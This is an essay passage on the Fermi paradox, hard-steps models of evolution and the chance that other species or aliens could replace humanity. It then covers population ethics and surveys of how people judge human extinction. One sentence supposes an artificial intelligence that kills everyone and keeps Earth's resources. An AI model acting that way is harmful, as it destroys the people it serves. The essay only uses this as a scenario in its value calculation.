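In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. Mogensen cites an estimate that the Milky Way has about a billion Earth-like planets. Most Earth-like planets in the universe are older than ours, and even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, or 1% of its age. Yet nobody has found any sign of visitors. This apparent conflict is called the Fermi paradox.

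People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each such star, the share of those planets that develop life, the share of planets with life that develop intelligence, the share of intelligent species that become detectable, and the number of years they stay detectable.

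Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the paradox arises because people estimate the number of civilisations using a single best guess for each factor. In their example, there are nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If we use the middle value of 0.1 for all nine, the chance of a civilisation at any given star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. Single guesses leave out the cases where a few low factors make the product tiny.

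In their main calculation, Sandberg and colleagues replace each factor in the Drake equation with a range that reflects current science. The widest range is for the rate at which life originates. They centre it on one origin per habitable planet, but one standard deviation in either direction multiplies or divides the rate by 10⁵⁰. Chemists don't know how large a molecule had to form by chance before evolution could begin, and the waiting time grows exponentially with the molecule's size.

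The average number of civilisations in the galaxy comes out at 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. The average is high because of the scenarios in which life starts easily, although about half the probability is on the galaxy having nobody else in it. Sandberg and colleagues then adjust the result for what astronomers have failed to find:

| Evidence taken into account | Chance we are alone in the Milky Way | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
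|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in a survey of other galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Searching nearby stars barely changes the odds, because astronomers have looked at so few. The last row changes them a lot, but only if we assume that civilisations can cross space and would leave traces we could recognise.

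The argument shows convincingly that an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise us. The percentages are less secure because they depend on the width of the range for the origin of life. If one standard deviation were a factor of 10¹⁰ instead of 10⁵⁰, the 38% in the first row would fall to about 10%. Sandberg and colleagues chose the range by judgement, and nobody has observed life beginning.

Sandberg and colleagues find that our failure to detect alien civilisations gives little support to the view, held by some people, that civilisations tend to destroy themselves. In their model, taking this silence into account lowers the median estimate of the share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but at most roughly halves the median estimate of how long a civilisation lasts. The silence is mainly evidence that life rarely starts, because we know so little about how it does.

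If so, a replacement from another star is unlikely even in the distant future. But we can't infer from this how likely a replacement is on Earth, where life has already started.

### Hard steps

Whether another species on Earth could take humanity's place depends on how hard the later stages of evolution were. The physicist Brandon Carter approached this question in 1983 by noticing that the time humans took to appear, roughly 5 billion years, is close to the 10 billion or so that the Sun will shine steadily. No obvious mechanism links the pace of evolution to the life of a star, so the two numbers could have differed by a factor of a thousand.

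Carter reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than any planet stays habitable, then it almost never evolves. On the few planets where it does, it has to evolve before the planet stops being habitable, and may well do so late. Carter preferred this explanation and concluded that beings like us are very rare.

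Carter thought that evolution must have passed through one or more *hard steps*, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as steps that were "against the odds within the allowed time". If a planet passes n such steps while it is habitable, the last one comes on average after a fraction n/(n + 1) of the habitable period. That is halfway through for one step and 80% of the way through for four. Carter's original figures suggested one or two steps. According to more recent work, complex life on Earth has only about another billion years left, so we arrived roughly 80% of the way through the habitable period, which suggests four steps.

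In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue that there may be no hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which biologists often take as a sign that it was improbable.

Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that it happened several times and the other lines died out. Plants and algae, for example, can photosynthesise because an ancestor took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out, nobody would know there had been a second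 case.

The other explanation is that the first species to make a breakthrough prevented any others from making it. For example, early life may have eaten or outcompeted any life that arose later. Humans may have done the same. Some researchers think our ancestors drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

Mills and colleagues suggest that humans came so late because the Earth wasn't ready for them sooner. Judging by the highest human settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, and the air has reliably held that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the Earth's history. Low oxygen is thus the kind of delay that Carter found it hard to think of. But Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted his model, and their alternative requires that the rise in oxygen was itself likely.

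Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the environment caused long delays but still thinks evolution included improbable "hard steps". He thinks that oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells were both improbable, and that each took hundreds of millions of years to transform the planet. If these delays add up to 1.5 billion years, the best-fitting number of hard steps falls from four to between two and three, and he counts human-like intelligence as one of them.

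Telescopes could settle part of this dispute. Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly find no planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life. The 2025 journal version of *A reassessment* predicts that such atmospheres will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Neither result would show whether intelligence is likely to evolve once a planet has animals, and the chance of another species replacing humanity on Earth depends on that.

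### Whether intelligence would evolve again on Earth

If humans died out and other animals survived, evolution would need to repeat only the last step, from animals to a technological species. Suppose such a species is equally likely to appear in any year, and the average wait for one is T billion years. If the Earth stays suitable for another billion years, the chance that one appears in that time is 1 − e^(−1/T).

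| Average wait | Chance within a billion years |
|---|---|
| 100 million years | Over 99.9% |
| 500 million years | 86% |
| 1 billion years | 63% |
| 5.7 billion years | 16% |
| 50 billion years | 2% |

The fourth row uses Watson's estimate of the Earth's whole habitable lifetime. A hard step would take longer than that on average, so if Watson is right that human-like intelligence is a hard step, the chance of a replacement on Earth is below 16%. If Mills and colleagues are right, the chance could be much higher. Someone undecided between the second and fourth rows might put it at about half.

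The history of life on Earth doesn't show which row is right. Complex animals have existed for more than 500 million years and have produced one technological species. This seems to favour the second row, but we were bound to find at least one such species on our own planet, however unlikely it was to evolve, because otherwise nobody would be here to ask the question.

Watson thinks intelligence was a hard step because he sees no fundamental obstacle to a technological species appearing at any time in the last 500 million years, yet one appeared only recently. Mills and colleagues point out that most of the ingredients of intelligence are widespread. Crows use tools, wolves can follow another animal's gaze, and octopuses became clever even though their last common ancestor with us was probably a tiny worm. If competition from humans has held other species back, our extinction would remove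 that obstacle. However, chimpanzees have had as long as we have since our lines split, and they haven't developed advanced technology.

The chance that another intelligent species would take our place also depends on what causes our extinction. Germs spread less easily between distantly related species, so an engineered pandemic would probably spare most other animals. Mogensen notes that on Ord's estimates, such pandemics make up a fifth of the existential risk this century. A disaster that killed every large animal would set evolution back much further. Oxygen is also likely to decline again before the Earth becomes wholly uninhabitable, which would leave less time for large-brained animals.

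Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, adds that a new species would also have to survive. He compares the chance that humans will avoid extinction with the chance that a new intelligent species will both evolve and avoid extinction. If humans and the new species would each have a 50% chance of lasting, and the new species has a 63% chance of evolving, then intelligence on Earth has a 31.5% chance (63% × 50%) of lasting through the new species, compared with 50% through humans. Because a replacement also has to evolve, it would have to be better than us at surviving just to match our chances. Tonn concludes that humans are the best bet for life on Earth.

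### Civilisations that spread

Replacements for humanity could also come from beyond Earth. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. It models "loud" civilisations, which expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the regions they occupy.

In the hard-steps model, the chance of passing n steps in a given time grows in proportion to that time raised to the power n. With six steps, the middle estimate of Hanson and colleagues, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. The smallest stars can shine for up to 20 trillion years, so most advanced life should appear around them far in the future, and humanity's arrival only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang looks like an extraordinary coincidence. Hanson and colleagues calculate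 that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues suggest that there is a deadline for intelligent life to appear. If loud civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from appearing in their territory, any species that finds itself in an empty region must have evolved early. Hanson and colleagues suppose that we don't see these civilisations because they expand at close to the speed of light, so their light would reach us only shortly before they did.

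With these assumptions, they estimate that loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. If humanity died out, its neighbours would take over the galaxies it would have settled. The delay would waste some starlight, and bright stars would burn out in the meantime, but 2 billion years is only 0.01% of the lifetime of the longest-lived stars.

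If this picture is right, humans are far more replaceable than Ord's argument assumes. But the picture relies on a single observation, the date at which we exist. Planets around small stars might not be suitable for advanced life, in which case we aren't early. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes life elsewhere must follow a path like Earth's, when life on ocean worlds, for example, might not. Watson's revised count of two or three hard steps also makes it less puzzling that we appear so early, and if there are no hard steps, as Mills and colleagues suggest, most of the puzzle disappears.

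Civilisations should then be common, which makes it harder to explain why we haven't detected any. Mills and colleagues say that most people who search for alien signals aren't troubled by this, because they have searched so little of the sky.

### How much a replacement would make up for

These possibilities can all go into one calculation. Let V now stand for the value of the future if humanity survives. Suppose that if humanity dies out, others will use the same resources with probability q and achieve a share s of that value. Their expected contribution is qsV, so the expected loss from extinction is:

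V − qsV = (1 − qs)V

With q = 0.5 and s = 0.8, the loss is 60% of V. If V is Bostrom's conservative figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the loss is equivalent to 6 × 10¹⁵ lives, or 750,000 for each person alive today.

| q | s | Share of V lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 150% |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | −20% |

The argument from future lives can still hold after a large discount because the number of future lives is so large. Even on the lower estimate of 12,500 future people for each person alive today, qs would have to reach 0.99992 before the expected loss fell to one future life per present person, and nothing known about evolution or aliens justifies such confidence.

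The last two rows show that the quality of the replacement can matter more than its probability. If others would create as much misery as we would have created happiness, s is −1 and our extinction is worse than if nobody followed us. If they would do 1.5 times as well as we would, and are likely enough to appear, our extinction is a gain on the total view. We know even less about the values of aliens than about those of our distant descendants. Unless we have some reason to expect aliens to do better than us, qs should stay below 1.

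The discount differs between existential risks. A pandemic might leave the Earth free for another species, but in a permanent dystopia humans would still occupy it and could stop any other civilisation from arising. In that case q is close to zero and nearly all of V is lost, or more than V if the dystopia is worse than nothing. The same is true if an artificial intelligence kills everyone, keeps control of the Earth's resources and uses them for nothing good. Anyone who thinks a replacement is likely should therefore worry more about these outcomes than about equally probable pandemics.

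The calculation also depends on humans and their replacements competing for the same resources. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, as Thorstad assumes, humanity can expect to last only about 500 years. A species that evolved in 100 million years would then almost certainly have the Earth to itself whether humans died out this century or several centuries later. Its welfare would be the same either way, so it would not make up for any of the loss from humans dying out earlier. Someone this pessimistic should assign a much smaller value to V, but has no reason to discount it further because another species might replace us.

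The possibility that other intelligent life could take humanity's place does not make the deaths of the 8 billion people alive today any less bad, nor does it reduce the loss that a conservative like Cohen would see in the end of humanity.

### How other beings can affect the value of human lives

On the total view, a human life counts the same however many aliens there are, but this isn't so on the *average view*, on which an outcome is better the higher its average welfare. Suppose humanity's survival would add 1,000 lives with a welfare of 3 each, and the background population (everyone whose existence and welfare don't depend on our survival) is a million.

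| Average welfare of the background population | Average after adding the 1,000 lives | Verdict of the average view | Verdict of the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.998 | Worse | Better by 3,000 |
| −2 | −1.995 | Better | Better by 3,000 |

The 1,000 people have the same good lives in both rows. Adding them lowers the average when the others are happier and raises it when the others are miserable.

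The size of the effect follows a simple rule. If n people with welfare w join N people whose average is a, the average changes by:

n(w − a)/(N + n)

When N is very large, the bottom of the fraction is nearly the same for every choice, so we can rank the choices by n(w − a). This is 1,000 × (3 − 5) = −2,000 in the first row and 1,000 × (3 + 2) = 5,000 in the second. A critical-level view with its critical level set at a would score the lives in exactly this way. Mogensen credits Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas (2020) with showing that average views behave approximately like this when the background population is large enough.

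They showed the same for *variable-value views*, which multiply average welfare by a number that grows with the population but levels off. Doubling a village of 100 people might nearly double the multiplier, while doubling a population of trillions would hardly change it. If humans and their descendants are the only beings who count, the first generations can matter on such a view much as they do on the total view. If the universe is already full of aliens, the view works like the average view, and the value of our survival depends on how happy the aliens are.

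On the average view, adding bad lives can even be an improvement if existing lives are worse. For example, adding 1,000 people with a welfare of −1 to a million people at −2 raises the average. Parfit imagined a world where sadistic tyrants make most people's lives far worse than nothing and would torment the next generation slightly less. The average view implies that it would be better for the victims to have children, which most philosophers think is absurd.

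Nobody knows the actual background average. On Earth, the background consists mostly of wild animals that have already lived, and their lives may have been bad on balance. The average on other planets may differ because, as Mogensen points out, the Earth's background leaves out the Earth's future, which depends on whether we survive, whereas the background on distant planets includes everything that will ever happen there. Someone who expects humanity to have a wonderful future should therefore also consider that aliens may have wonderful futures, which would raise the average that human lives have to exceed.

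### Whether ethics can ignore distant aliens

On average and variable-value views, whether to prevent a pandemic on Earth can depend on how well off creatures in another galaxy are, even if nothing we do could affect them. Their welfare surely shouldn't matter to that decision, and many people take this as a reason to reject these views. Parfit similarly objected that whether we should have children shouldn't depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. The total view seems to avoid the problem because it can leave out everyone our choices don't affect.

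Mogensen argues that risk makes the problem harder to escape than it looks. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should maximise expected *utility*, a measure of how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. If a totalist's utility rises in step with total welfare, without limit, she should prefer some gambles to every outcome they could have. Suppose a gamble has a 1/2 chance of creating 2 units of welfare, a 1/4 chance of creating 4, a 1/8 chance of creating 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected total, so the expected total is infinite, although the welfare created in each outcome is finite. To rule out such preferences, natural extensions of the standard theory require utility to have a limit.

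Utility with both an upper and a lower bound can't rise in a straight line as total welfare increases. Mogensen considers an S-shaped curve, steepest where the world as a whole is neither good nor bad and flatter towards both ends. Suppose that utility is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the total welfare of the universe in some very large unit. Suppose also that human survival has an equal chance of adding 3 units or subtracting 2, and that extinction leaves the total unchanged.

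| Welfare of everyone else | Utility of extinction | Expected utility of survival | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.060 | Survival |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.536 | Survival |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.976 | Extinction |

Survival adds half a unit of expected welfare in every case. But if the rest of the universe is very good, a further gain adds almost nothing to utility, while a loss still matters. If the rest is terrible, a further loss lowers utility very little. With the rest of the universe at −5, someone following this curve would choose survival even if the possible gain were 2 and the possible loss 3, which means humanity would be expected to make things worse.

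So a totalist whose utility is bounded may also have to think about aliens. Unlike on the average view, they don't change her ranking of outcomes, so she could ignore them if she knew how the human future would go. But nobody knows whether humanity will survive, and aliens affect how large a risk she should take under that uncertainty.

She can still reject the limit on utility. Mogensen says that many people understandably find such a limit incredible, and they may prefer to accept that some gambles seem better than any of their possible outcomes. Or she can accept a limit and suppose that the utility curve bends very slowly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch, so everyday decisions could safely ignore the rest of the universe. Mogensen thinks that even the difference between human extinction and survival might fall within such a stretch, but that depends on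 how slowly the curve bends, which the theory of rational choice doesn't determine.

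## What people judge when asked about extinction

Philosophers often reject a theory of value because most people would find its implications absurd. Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about his three outcomes and to see a greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99% than between that war and the one that kills everyone. Psychologists have since tested his prediction.

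### Testing Parfit's prediction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. Participants who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse, with a correlation of 0.51 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

For the main experiments, Schubert and colleagues adapted Parfit's three outcomes to no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and total extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. The researchers counted anyone who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

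The first gap is four times as large as the second when measured in deaths. On the total view, the second gap is larger if the combined welfare of everyone born later would be more than 0.6 times the remaining welfare of people alive today. Almost anyone who expects a long, good future and counts later lives equally should therefore choose the second gap.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to this control version or to one of four variations:

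- *Zebras*: the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- *Sterilisation*: it leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, but kills nobody.
- *Reminder*: the text asks participants to consider the long-term consequences, and says that humanity could recover and have a long future unless everyone dies.
- *Very good future*: if anyone survives, humanity recovers and lives for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way".

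They repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. They also gave the first and last versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
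| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people. These shares leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes differently, about a sixth of the British control group and a third of the Oxford one. Some of them may have thought extinction better than a ruined world with survivors. Including everyone in the British control group lowers the share who found extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 19%.

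### Why so few found extinction uniquely bad

Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims of human extinction and overlook the long term. They think people feel less strongly about the deaths of individual zebras, and so pay more attention to the loss of the species. People were more likely to treat the end of a species as a special loss when the species wasn't their own. This doesn't mean that anyone values zebras more than humans, but it fits poorly with the suggestion that people worry about extinction because they think humanity is uniquely precious.

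In the sterilisation version nobody is killed, and the share rose by 23 percentage points in Britain and by 10 in the United States, though the US rise was not quite statistically significant. But forced sterilisation seriously injures anyone who wants children, and the first gap still contains four times as many victims as the second. The childless world would have been a cleaner test, because nobody in it is forced.

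The reminder told participants little that they couldn't have worked out for themselves, yet it raised the British share by 27 points, so many people apparently hadn't thought about the long term. But half of the British participants still chose the first gap after the reminder, so this can't be the whole explanation. They may have expected a mediocre future, doubted that the survivors would recover, or given later people little weight.

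In the very good future version, which rules out the first two explanations, the share rose by another 26 points in Britain and 27 in the United States. Even with a wonderful future at stake, 23% of British and 33% of American participants thought that the deaths of 80% of people were the bigger difference. Their answers fit an equivalence view or a strong version of the present claim, but the experiment can't distinguish the two.

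It also can't show why some people changed their answers. Only the version with a very good future included the statement that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. Some participants may have responded more to that loss, which matters to Knutzen, than to the loss of happy lives.

The people focused on existential risk gave very different answers, but this is weak evidence that Parfit's view is correct. Some probably chose the cause because they already agreed with him, and others may have learned the view from his arguments. Only 28 of them answered the control version of the question.

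### Extinction compared with other priorities

People can think extinction is terrible and still prefer to spend money on hospitals. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in the United States and one in China. About two-thirds of participants in both countries said that extinction within the next century would be bad. Between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither.

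Of 185 Americans surveyed, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other goals, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

People disagreed sharply, which that average doesn't show. The standard deviation was 2.7. It would have been about 2.3 if people had spread their answers evenly over the eight places, so many must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

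The group that ranked the goals gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction this century. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is 410 million expected deaths, so sixth place seems low even if later generations don't count. But how high a goal should rank also depends on what money can achieve. In another study, two-thirds of participants agreed that society could meaningfully reduce the risk, although some may have doubted that anyone knows how.

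Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. The median answer was 30% among the 185 Americans and 40% among 143 people in China. They then tried to change people's priorities in two experiments.

In the first experiment, with 1,000 Americans, half began by considering a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million, and said how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This made the scale of extinction more obvious, and the median likelihood they required to make preventing extinction the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%. But they gave extinction almost the same priority over other issues as the control group did. The difference was 0.07 standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small.

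In the second study, half of the 568 American participants took a short course on expected value. Their priorities didn't change either, although the course lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction to 5%, compared with 12% in the control group. If people's priorities came from a calculation like Bostrom's, changing the inputs should have changed the priorities.

### Judgments about adding lives

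Bostrom's calculation also assumes that adding happy people makes the world better. Narveson denied this, and Broome called the denial an intuition. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues found in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022) that ordinary people don't seem to share that intuition.

In one study, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives are neither good nor bad, then judged whether adding one more person would make it better or worse. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), adding an extremely happy person scored 5.1 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.1. Both differences from the neutral score of 4 are large effects (1.07 and 0.75 standard deviations). The differences are about equal in points, so the participants as a group didn't think the unhappy life mattered more.

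A second study, with 369 Americans, found the same symmetry and also found that the size of the existing population matters. Adding a happy person scored 5.6 in an empty world and 4.7 in a world of 10 billion. This fits Hurka's suggestion that extra people add less value as the population grows. It also fits the average view, because one new person can change the average much only in an empty world.

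These results don't refute the procreation asymmetry, which is about reasons for having children. A couple can think a happy child would improve the world without thinking they have any reason to conceive one. Caviola and colleagues cite a closer test of the asymmetry by the economist Dean Spears, who asked people whether a future child's happiness or suffering was relevant to a couple's decision about having the child. Nearly 75% said both were, and only 15% said suffering was relevant but happiness wasn't.

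People gave suffering more weight when they judged a whole world instead of one extra life. In a study of 474 Americans, participants were asked about a world where everyone was either extremely happy or extremely unhappy. On average, they thought it better for that world to exist only if about 75% of its people were happy. This may be because the study's example of suffering, torture, is more intense than its example of happiness, falling in love. So Caviola and colleagues told another 278 people that the good and bad experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average required share of happy people fell to 62%, and the most common answer was 51%.

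Earlier evidence suggested that perhaps one person in ten today has a life not worth living. A world like that would pass both of these tests, at least if the good and bad lives were about equally intense. It would fail a stricter test reported in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, in which people who imagined pushing a button to create a new world wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. The Center campaigns for giving priority to suffering, but the difference between the tests is believable, since most of us are more cautious about causing something than about judging it.

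People also don't want the population to be as large as possible. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 Americans to choose between two civilisations, one ten times the size of the other, with everyone in both equally happy or equally unhappy. Scores above 4 favour the larger one.

| | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone happy | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
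| Everyone unhappy | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

On the total view, the preference for more happy people should not fade as the numbers grow, let alone reverse at a billion. The instructions ruled out overcrowding, but some participants mentioned it anyway. Answers in other studies in the series also conflicted with the total view. Participants preferred to add suffering people to an even more miserable world, because this raised average happiness. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, they moved towards the total view.

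### Questions and people left out

No survey seems to have asked a broad sample of people whether humanity's replacement by flourishing conscious machines would be a loss. The nearest evidence is about whether such machines should exist or would be conscious. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which drew on 3,500 responses from Americans in 2021 and 2023, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. Supporters may want to keep humans in charge, but they may also fear creating machines that suffer.

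In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median forecast of 51 experts was that 60% of citizens will believe conscious machines exist ten years after someone creates the first one. The experts expected friendships and romances with AI systems to encourage this belief. If they are right, people's views about replacement might change considerably within that decade.

The studies of extinction and population ethics recruited participants in Britain, the United States and China, but none in India, Africa, Latin America or the Middle East, where most people might answer differently for religious reasons. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* invited readers to take a survey designed by Torres and others, and one reader objected that humanity will not end if one of the Abrahamic religions is true. Someone who believes in immortal souls may not think a catastrophe that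 kills everyone would end humanity.

### Whether these judgments are evidence about value

No instrument measures value directly, so we test theories of value against our moral judgments. We would reject a theory that implied it was fine to torture a child for fun. John Rawls thought that ethics should start from *considered judgments*, which people make calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake. He thought we should then adjust our judgments and principles until they fit together.

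The main arguments about extinction all rely on intuitive judgments. Cohen appeals to the museum director's reluctance to melt the statue, and Bostrom's sum depends on the judgment that a good life adds value to the world. Anyone who gives intuitions no weight must therefore give up the total view as well as its rivals.

Agreement among many people can also strengthen the evidence. The British control question had 213 respondents. If each had a 60% chance of being right and judged independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But a bias they all shared would make the majority unreliable, however many people the researchers asked.

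Most survey answers are not what Rawls called considered judgments. Caviola and colleagues say that their participants mostly reported beliefs that had probably formed without reflection. The limited evidence available suggests that reflection moves people towards Parfit's view that extinction is uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues gave participants puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and people who solved more of them were somewhat more likely to hold that view. But being good at puzzles doesn't make someone a good judge of value. The reminder about the long term also drew people's attention to only one consideration. A reminder of how frightened the victims would be might have moved them the other way.

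The reminder shows how much the framing of a question can affect the answer. It is reasonable to change your mind about extinction on learning that the future will be wonderful, because that is a new fact, but it is less reassuring if you change it because somebody told you to think about the future. Answers were similarly unstable across the two experiments by Coleman and colleagues. Both control groups compared extinction with the same five issues on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores favour preventing extinction. One group averaged +0.54 and the other −0.68, perhaps because the earlier questions differed.

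Torres's survey asked whether "a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good", a question that even specialists can read in two ways. A commenter on Daily Nous pointed out that "good" could mean better than nothing at all or better than a world with humans in it. A forest full of contented deer might be good in the first sense but not the second.

Some answers are still informative despite these problems. In every sample, including the one in China, a clear majority judged that extinction would be bad. Judgments about whether it would be *uniquely* bad shifted with small changes in wording, so they deserve much less trust.

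People also respond poorly to large numbers. In one experiment that Caviola and colleagues describe, people offered about the same amount of money to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. In another, they preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, choosing the larger share over the larger number. If our feelings are about the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, they are a poor guide to how much 10¹⁶ future lives matter.

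Totalists conclude that we should trust our judgments about small cases and use arithmetic for large ones. That is sensible for birds, because nobody doubts that each bird counts, but it is riskier for future people, because the arithmetic also multiplies any mistake about a single life, such as choosing the wrong critical level.

### The debunking argument

When utilitarianism conflicts with our intuitions, either could be at fault, as Caviola and Greene point out in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*. A *debunking argument* tries to show that the intuition is at fault by explaining where it came from without assuming that it is true.

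When applied to the claim that humans have special value, the argument is that our ancestors survived by caring more for their children and companions than for other creatures, so evolution would have led us to rate humans highly whether or not they have special value. Our high rating may still be correct, but it isn't evidence that humans have that value.

Suppose someone is 50% confident that humans have special value, and then learns that nearly everybody believes it. If there was a 95% chance that people would believe it whether or not it was true, she should stay at 50%. If there was a 95% chance that they would believe it if it was true, but only a 19% chance if it was false, her confidence should rise to 83%. The debunker thinks our situation is like the first case.

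Evolution explains attachment to family and group much better than attachment to a species of 8 billion strangers. It may also explain why people in the control condition focused on the victims better than it explains attachment to the species, since our ancestors benefited from helping people in visible danger but not from planning for the next million years. If so, anyone who distrusts attachment to humanity because it evolved should also distrust the majority's judgment that extinction isn't uniquely bad.

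The usual reply is that arguments of this kind would discredit nearly all of morality. Evolution also explains why we think that pain is bad, that parents should look after their children and that people should return favours. If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, it discredits these too, along with the belief that happiness is good, which the total view needs. The philosopher Guy Kahane argued in 2011 that attempts to debunk only selected moral beliefs tend to undermine the others as well. Someone who uses evolution against the human claim may have no values left for judging humanity's future.

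Sharon Street, who gave a well-known version of the evolutionary argument in 2006, concluded from it that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them, not that we know nothing about values. On her view, a deep and stable attachment to humanity could be part of what makes humanity valuable to us.

A debunker who wants to challenge only some evolved beliefs needs a more selective test than whether a belief has an evolutionary origin. One possibility is to ask whether the belief would change if the believer belonged to a different group. Any creature that feels pain has reason to think that pain is bad. But intelligent aliens who had evolved as we did would presumably believe that *their* species had special value, and people in 2300 may feel that lives in 2300 matter most. This gives some reason to doubt that human lives or present lives have special value, and that reason doesn't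 apply to the badness of pain.

Frick's version of the human claim does better on this test, because he bases humanity's value on capacities that other species could share. We might still be biased about which capacities matter, just as a species of intelligent migrating birds might rank a sense of direction above moral reasoning. The test is less of a problem for Williams, since he never claimed that humans are important to the universe. A person who sides with humanity because she is human can expect aliens to side with their own kind, without thinking that she or they are mistaken.
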